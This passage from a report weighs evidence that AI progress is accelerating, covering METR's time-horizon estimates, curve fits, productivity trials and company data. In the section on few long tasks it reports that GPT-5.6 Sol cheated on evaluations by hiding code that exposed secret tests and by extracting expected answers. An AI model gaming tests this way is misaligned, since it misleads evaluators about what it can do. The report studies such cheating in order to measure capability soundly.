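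The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks for version 1.1, removed 15 and changed 53. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend since 2023 steeper, although the models hadn't changed. On the original tasks, the range for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which overlaps widely with the 162 to 223 days for the whole period since 2019. The evidence for acceleration is therefore noticeably stronger on the new tasks than on the old ones. METR considers the new set better but says it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

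METR also found a mistake in its statistics, which it corrected on 3 March 2026. Its curve-fitting program penalised steep slopes, a common way to avoid fitting noise, but the penalty made every curve a little too flat. Most of the evidence for a strong model comes from tasks shorter than its horizon, where its success rate is high. A curve that falls too gently from there reaches 50 per cent at too long a task length, which overstates the horizon. For a weak model, the same error understates it. The mistake therefore slightly exaggerated growth. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent, equivalent to less than a month of progress at the rate since 2024.

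Some of the remaining uncertainties are larger, including the effect of occasional failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the fitted curve. METR tested this effect by counting every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record. Its 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

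Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls to about 7 hours when the tasks that METR has made public are left out. Nearly all of the difference came from the model's strong results on a handful of those tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the research problems. METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

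The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 per cent of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Some tasks rank among the longest partly because someone overestimated their length, so the best models get credit for longer tasks than they completed. A simulation that tries to remove this noise lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to about 7.6 hours, or 5.3 hours without the public tasks. METR warns against relying on either number. When it capped every task at eight hours, the horizons of recent models fell by only 10 to 15 per cent, so a few grossly overestimated tasks can't explain the long horizons.

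These adjustments affect the newest models most, so they matter for judging whether progress is accelerating. If the horizon went from one hour in February 2025 to 12 hours a year later, it doubled in a little over three months. The lower estimates of 7.6 and 5.3 hours give doubling times of about four months and nearly five months. All three are shorter than the seven months of the longer trend. Progress probably did accelerate after 2024, even allowing for METR's doubts about its own method, but a doubling time of 89 days looks like the fast end of the plausible range.

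Other estimates of the doubling time are also near four months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, that means a doubling every 4.3 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the doubling time of METR's 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). On the institute's own series of cybersecurity tasks, 2026 models did better than the earlier trend predicted. This series provides a check that doesn't depend on METR's choice of tasks, though it covers a single field.

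None of this is evidence that the growth rate keeps rising. METR's original study compared an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better. A single speed-up in 2024 is enough to explain the later results.

### Exponential or S-curve?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a curve that levels off fits the data at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a single S-curve to METR's original time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve, but the inflection point of that curve was far in the future.

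Such different answers are possible because the early part of an S-curve is almost exactly exponential. The S-curve σ(*x*) equals e^*x* / (1 + e^*x*). Well before the inflection point, e^*x* is tiny, so the denominator is close to 1 and the curve is close to e^*x*. At *x* = −4, the S-curve is only 2 per cent below the exponential, and at *x* = −2 it is 12 per cent below. Even at the inflection point, *x* = 0, it is only a factor of two below. METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so a single horizon measurement can hardly distinguish the curves until growth is already bending away from the exponential. METR objects to fitting S-curves at all for a related reason. When only the early part of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

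Ge and colleagues also propose a reason for growth to level off. In their second model, the horizon *h* is a product:

*h* = *γ*₁ · *b* · (1 + *γ*₂ · *r*)

The base capability, *b*, comes mainly from bigger models and more data. The reasoning capability, *r*, comes from the extra training that reasoning models receive, and is zero for other models. Both follow S-curves, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set how much each contributes. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so reasoning can keep the total rising after the base has slowed down. The total alone might therefore look like one long exponential instead of two S-curves.

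In the fitted model, base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. Growth would then taper off unless developers found another technique as important as reasoning. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential curve until about 3 July 2026, then diverges from it.

The evidence for Ge and colleagues' curves is weaker than the fit suggests. The typical error is about 5 minutes for their single S-curve, 14 for their two-part model and 18 for METR's exponential. But METR's interval for the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in their data, ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so a difference of 13 minutes means little. Measuring errors in minutes also gives the early models almost no weight. An error of 5 minutes counts the same for GPT-5, where it is trivial, as for GPT-4, where it exceeds the whole horizon. METR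 fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so errors count in proportion to the horizon's length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that their two-part model has more adjustable numbers than METR's, and that they tested both models on the data used to fit them. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative and accept that exponential growth may continue.

Later models have exceeded the ceiling implied by the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, in this case June 2025. The leading models before and after that date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the original tasks, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55 per cent on the new tasks, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives a little over five hours. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and even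 the lower end of its interval was 8.5 hours. METR's original exponential was also too low. Doubling every seven months from one hour in February 2025 would have given about four hours by April 2026.

The two-part model is harder to rule out. In this model, both S-curves had passed their halfway points by June 2026, so neither factor could more than double after that, and the horizon, which is their product, could grow less than fourfold. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach that limit by about February 2027. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR published results on longer tasks in November 2026 and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. That counts against a plateau in mid-2026, but five months is too short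 to exclude the beginning of a slowdown.

Continued growth would not settle the wider argument, because Ge and colleagues expect growth to end only if breakthroughs stop, and each new technique can start another S-curve and postpone the plateau. *METR Time Horizons* gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it used a small part of their computing power. Raising its share from 1 per cent to 50 per cent gives it fifty times as much computing power without any increase in the total. After that, the amount can at most double unless the total grows. If this explanation is right, progress could be unusually fast for a time after 2024 and then slow without stopping.

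### Few long tasks, and models that cheat

METR can find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50 per cent only if it has tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those 31. Five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

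Task-length estimates for the latest models are uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, which is equivalent to about 11 months of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. The same doubt applies to the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos, because the two models' intervals overlap almost completely.

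The 80 per cent horizon is easier to measure because the set still has plenty of tasks of that length. Naam puts it at 4 hours for Mythos, while METR's figures imply about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Fitting a different curve could raise the Opus figure to as much as 140 minutes, which is still well below the figure for Mythos. The jump could be a lasting change of pace or the result of one unusually good model, which is the same question Todd raised about Anthropic's index.

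Cheating became another obstacle in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol once hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the secret tests, and another time extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those runs.

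Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of tasks honestly, cheats on another 40 per cent and fails the rest. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 67 per cent if the evaluator excludes those runs. If the log-odds of success shifted by the same amount at every task length, and fell by 0.6 with each doubling of length, counting cheating as success would give a horizon eight times as long as counting it as failure. Counting it as success is too generous, because the model never solved those tasks, but counting it as failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of them honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there.

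In September, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks. One was a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. A few difficult tasks may reveal more about a strong model than a couple of hundred that it mostly passes, but the results don't extend the earlier curve of task lengths.

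### From clean tasks to messy work

Every task in version 1.1 has a clear goal and a result that a computer can check. The people who set the human times start each task without background knowledge. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than someone who already knows the project. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do work that takes an experienced employee two hours.

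METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. If the gap between clean and messy work is steady, the horizon on messy work would be shorter but would double just as fast. If the gap is widening, METR's chart also exaggerates the speed of progress. Naam argues that the gap is widening, using data from inside AI companies that suggest 80 per cent horizons on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

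Some evidence suggests that the trend extends beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends, but the lengths of the horizons differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a single figure can't describe AI as a whole. Much of the data for other fields is less reliable than METR's own.

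METR's November update included work that requires judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised exaggerated claims about AI, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

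These failures are especially relevant to self-sustaining acceleration because AI would have to take over work such as choosing research directions and designing good experiments. Both are hard to grade, which makes reinforcement learning less useful for them. The horizon on clean software tasks can keep doubling for some time while models remain poor at this kind of work. But METR has only begun to test judgement in this way, and one round of results isn't enough to tell how quickly models are improving at it.

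## Controlled trials and workplace studies

Benchmarks and time horizons measure what a model can do alone on a prepared task, not how much faster people do their ordinary work with its help. That speedup also depends on how long people spend explaining the task, waiting, and checking and repairing the answer. Researchers can measure it with a randomised trial, in which they decide by chance which tasks people may use AI for and compare the results. If people chose for themselves, they would use AI where it works best, and the comparison would partly reflect their choice of tasks.

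*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported an encouraging result from an early trial in which programmers wrote a web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, took 56 per cent less time than those without it. But a basic web server is a standard exercise, and Copilot's model had probably been trained on many similar programs, so the result is weak evidence of how much the tool speeds up the work most programmers are paid to do.

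### METR's trial of experienced developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a trial they ran for METR on programmers' own work. They paid $150 an hour to 16 developers, who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The tasks took about two hours on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could use other tools or none.

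Developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent. On a task that would take an hour without AI, they would have taken about 71 minutes but believed they had taken 48. Outside experts' forecasts were further off. Economists predicted a 39 per cent saving, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38 per cent.

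METR's interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so the effect may have been small. The setting was also hard for AI, because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, the developers already knew them well, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. One participant wrote in the forum post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that anyone still citing it three months later would be making a mistake. The finding about perception has held up better. Programmers who had worked both with and without AI during the trial could not tell that it was slowing them down.

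### The follow-up, and why developers wouldn't give up AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. For those ten, tasks now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated saving was 4 per cent, and the interval also included zero.

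METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

This kind of selection can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI would save 20 per cent of the developer's time. If the developer holds back those four tasks from the study, METR would measure no saving.

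Other problems were less serious. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took, and one developer never finished a task that was randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, and by more than its estimates suggest, but it considers the data only very weak evidence of how much.

METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding work, but they would be artificial, like the exercises in earlier trials. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would discourage even more people from taking part. Participants also lose more by working without AI as the tools improve, so if AI's usefulness is accelerating, it will become harder to measure with controlled trials.

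### What workers believe they gain

Surveys rely on people's own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including engineers, academics, founders and managers. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates for the *value* of their work. Across three differently worded questions, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times what the value would have been without AI.

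Speed and value differ because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of ten, a tenfold gain in speed. But the dashboard may add little to the project, and the researcher might never have built it by hand. METR considers value closer to what matters for AI research, though people find it harder to estimate.

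On one of the questions, the median was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Respondents gave the first figure from memory, and METR's trial measured a slowdown that spring, though among different people. Even taken at face value, the answers don't show acceleration, since they imply a rise of 54 per cent in the first year and 25 per cent in the second.

There is also reason to be cautious about the survey results because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and because METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could check public work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

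Estimates based on records of actual use can also overstate how much AI speeds up work. METR (2026) analysed seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated that AI had sped up the assisted tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The analyst treated this as a soft upper bound on the real gain, because people give AI the work it does quickly and then do more of that work. The same problems affect the estimates that AI companies collect from their own employees.

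### A company that doubled its output

Company records can cover far more people than a trial, and for longer. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

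By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, a factor of 2.09. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose by a factor of 2.31.

He and colleagues attribute only part of this to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as pressure from the target itself. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. About 12 per cent came when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average effect at 14 and 18 per cent, though the second estimate was not statistically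 significant. All three estimates are positive, but the size of the effect is much less certain. He and colleagues think the two stricter methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The company had set a public target, so its engineers had a reason to inflate the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They don't seem to have done so. The median request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and bug fixes and new features grew faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

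He and colleagues still call their estimates an upper bound on what a typical company could expect. The company they studied was enthusiastic about AI, did not limit spending on the tools and had many new projects. The benefit was concentrated in newer code, where adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent. In projects begun before 2022, the increase was 12 per cent and not statistically significant, which is consistent with the slowdown METR found in large, mature projects. Doubling output was also expensive, with monthly spending on Claude Code rising from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

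Human review did not keep up. The company's volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but this measure would miss problems that take months to appear.

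### From code written to software used

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared the two over the following 30 weeks. The table shows the effects at successive stages of making software. A commit is a saved batch of related changes, and a release is a version that a project publishes for people to use.

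| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | All tools, including autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

The widely quoted 180 per cent increase in coding activity corresponds to the 2.8 in the commits row. It adds together effects on different people, such as those who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and those who adopted agents in 2025. It also averages each person's percentage change, which gives great weight to people who had written little code before. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three effects add up to an increase of about 90 per cent.

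Coding agents tend to write longer code for the same job, so some of the drop from lines to commits may not be a loss. The drop from commits to releases is harder to explain that way. Before a release, someone still has to review the changes, test them and decide that the version is ready.

Demirer and colleagues model this as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimated how easily one can replace the other, using the autocomplete results, and got an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a standard form of such a model, with both inputs set to 1 before AI arrives, it works like this:

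output = (0.75 · *x*^(−3) + 0.25 · *h*^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here *x* is the previous stage's output, *h* is human effort, and 0.75 is the estimated weight of the previous stage. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Autocomplete users wrote 3.28 times as many lines. With human effort unchanged, the formula predicts they would change 1.54 times as many files, close to the 1.51 that Demirer and colleagues measured. Applying the formula four more times, once for each remaining stage, gives 9 per cent more releases, compared with a measured 10 per cent.

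In this model, even if the amount of code grew without limit, the number of files could rise by at most 59 per cent, and the gain at the last stage would be only about 9 per cent. Writing even more code therefore achieves almost nothing unless AI also helps with the later stages. Agents have begun to do that. Autonomous agents can open pull requests themselves, and they raised the number of pull requests by 72 per cent and commits by 34 per cent. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised. Its close match to the five results is also less impressive than it looks, because two adjustable numbers in the model were fitted to those results.

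Some of the gain is also lost after release. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four online stores and found a broad increase since mid-2025, which was sharp in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store but barely visible on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of them failed to attract even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may need longer to gain users. People also have limited time for apps, so total use might stay flat even if the new ones were better. Software that companies write for themselves doesn't appear in these stores, so the data would miss AI's value there, which could be large.

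The developers chose when to adopt AI, and people often adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. To check for this bias, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23 per cent rise in commits. Even if that entire rise were bias, most of the 109 per cent effect of agents would remain. Bias of that size would matter more for releases, where the measured effect is small and the sample excludes everyone who had published nothing in the weeks before adoption.

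### Are newer models helping more?

AI's usefulness to programmers has clearly grown since 2022. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States and that this raised programmers' output by only 3.6 per cent. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates the 29 per cent figure to the end of 2024. A year later, the agent users in Demirer and colleagues' study gained far more. But the 3.6 per cent estimate covers programmers in general, while Demirer and colleagues' covers only people who had adopted an agent, so the difference doesn't give a growth rate.

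It is harder to tell whether the gains come from better models or from people learning to use them. Gains from learning should level off, while gains from better models could continue. Demirer and colleagues credit the models. They looked only at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, and found that the effect held steady for months, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025. There was no such rise among early users of autocomplete, whose model had not changed. A separate study by He and colleagues found that output grew with each developer's accumulated use, and could not isolate the effect of any new model. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, a month without a launch, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real release dates.

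Better models probably explain some of the gain. But Demirer and colleagues' data end in December 2025, so the rise after Opus 4.5 is based on about four weeks of data, and coding activity can increase temporarily when people try something new.

Each of these studies measures how useful AI was at a particular time. Detecting acceleration would require repeating the same measurement with several generations of models. METR has come closest to doing this. In its first study, developers' tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Within about a year, the ten developers who returned were saving an estimated 18 per cent of their time with AI. That suggests a real improvement, but there are only two measurements, and the second is unreliable. Publication is also slow. The records studied by He and colleagues end in April 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

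### Agents attempting research on their own

Forecasts of self-sustaining acceleration depend on AI doing research, which involves much more than writing code. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. The agents therefore could not look up the answers, and the original researchers could judge the results in detail. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is receiving data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and paid access to powerful chips for each question.

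The agents handled all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in mainly to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The original researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering had underestimated the agents, expecting them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The group's doubts about the research proved sound. Its median estimate of the chance of an acceptable paper had been 30 per cent.

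The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the researchers had first tried, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers criticised their drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

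If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train agents to do better research. The experiment can't show whether reviewers have this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew that AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A second run of one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, though it spent its whole budget in just over two days. The researchers could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its ability to do advanced AI research.

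The result is good evidence that mid-2026 agents could not run a research project unsupervised. It is weaker evidence about the pace of AI development, because companies may not need agents to run whole projects. Agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks with a clear score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress at the frontier comes from such tasks and how much requires open-ended research.

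## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies have evidence about their own progress that outsiders lack. They use models months before releasing them, and they record what work their researchers give to agents and how often the agents succeed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published some of this information in 2026. METR's investigation of Anthropic is the most important source, because METR tried to measure both how much faster the company's models were improving and how much of the speedup came from AI itself.

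### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data Anthropic provided included measurements from pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) and from reinforcement learning, the amount of training compute, and the benchmark scores of internal models, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did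 not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's systems. METR therefore relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

The published case for acceleration depends mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement differs slightly from this calculation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The table compares the main estimates.

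| Estimate | Recent growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in its document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's models including newer unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| METR, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for noise in the scores under one method of analysis. Changing the method gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and the lower end would mean almost no acceleration.

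METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR had data on newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks that with only the public models, one could still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at its old pace. That argument is much harder to make when the unreleased models are included. Outsiders know least about these models, yet as the last few points in the series, they have a large effect on the slope of the trend line.

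METR warns that the AECI may exaggerate the real improvement because, like the ECI, it is biased toward tasks that are easy to check. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had earlier suggested that Anthropic might tune its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks. Such tuning could produce a false acceleration only if it had increased since October 2025.

Readers also cannot check much of the evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's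 were unsure how to combine it.

METR's judgement still carries some weight. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But other analysts might interpret the same evidence differently, and they cannot examine it.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This counts against an unusually large increase in compute, one of Todd's two favoured explanations for Mythos Preview. METR roughly guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for attributing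 most of the acceleration to AI were redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

A growth rate of 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, AI alone would have added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, raising the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. This assumes that the causes add together, but if they multiply, the result is 1.9 to the power 0.8, which is also about 1.7. The two inputs, 1.9 and 80 per cent, are a larger source of uncertainty. Replacing 1.9 with METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and keeping the 80 per cent share, would put the pace due to AI alone between 1.24 and 2.6 times the old rate.

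People still direct the research, but AI can speed it up considerably before it can do research alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant. This is consistent with Kirgis and colleagues' finding that agents could do the engineering for a research project but could not produce an acceptable paper. However, METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

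The staff's estimates were much higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In an earlier METR trial, developers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, which is another reason for caution.

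Even so, a 12-fold gain for individuals would not necessarily contradict a doubling of overall progress. Cotra explains why with a simple model in which additional training compute and better methods each normally supply half of the growth in capability. If AI raises total growth from 1 to 1.72 while compute still contributes 0.5, better methods must contribute 1.22, or 2.44 times as much as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery increases with the square root of labour, so labour must increase about 6-fold (2.44 squared).

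Cotra starts from a full doubling and gets a labour factor of 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because researchers make the easier discoveries first, and faster progress uses them up sooner. She notes that this is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement isn't strong support for either number, though, because in the version above, METR's plausible range for overall progress gives a labour factor of 2 to 18, even before allowing for harder discoveries.

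A tenfold increase in labour in this sense is an extreme claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even a fourfold increase would mean Anthropic valued its AI tools as much as having staff who, without any AI, worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. According to the post, Anthropic's AI was very unlikely to be providing that much at the time.

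Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have proposed a different explanation. According to Naam's summary in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

Their finding and METR's can both be partly right. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. Some spending on inputs is spending on AI. By October, the average OpenAI researcher was using agents worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. An economist could count that as an increase in inputs, while METR could count the agents' results as a contribution from AI. The distinction matters for self-sustaining acceleration because progress that requires rapidly rising spending will slow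 down when the spending does. METR had better access to Anthropic's data, but its figure of 80 per cent is an informed guess as long as its reasons remain secret.

### Was Anthropic catching up?

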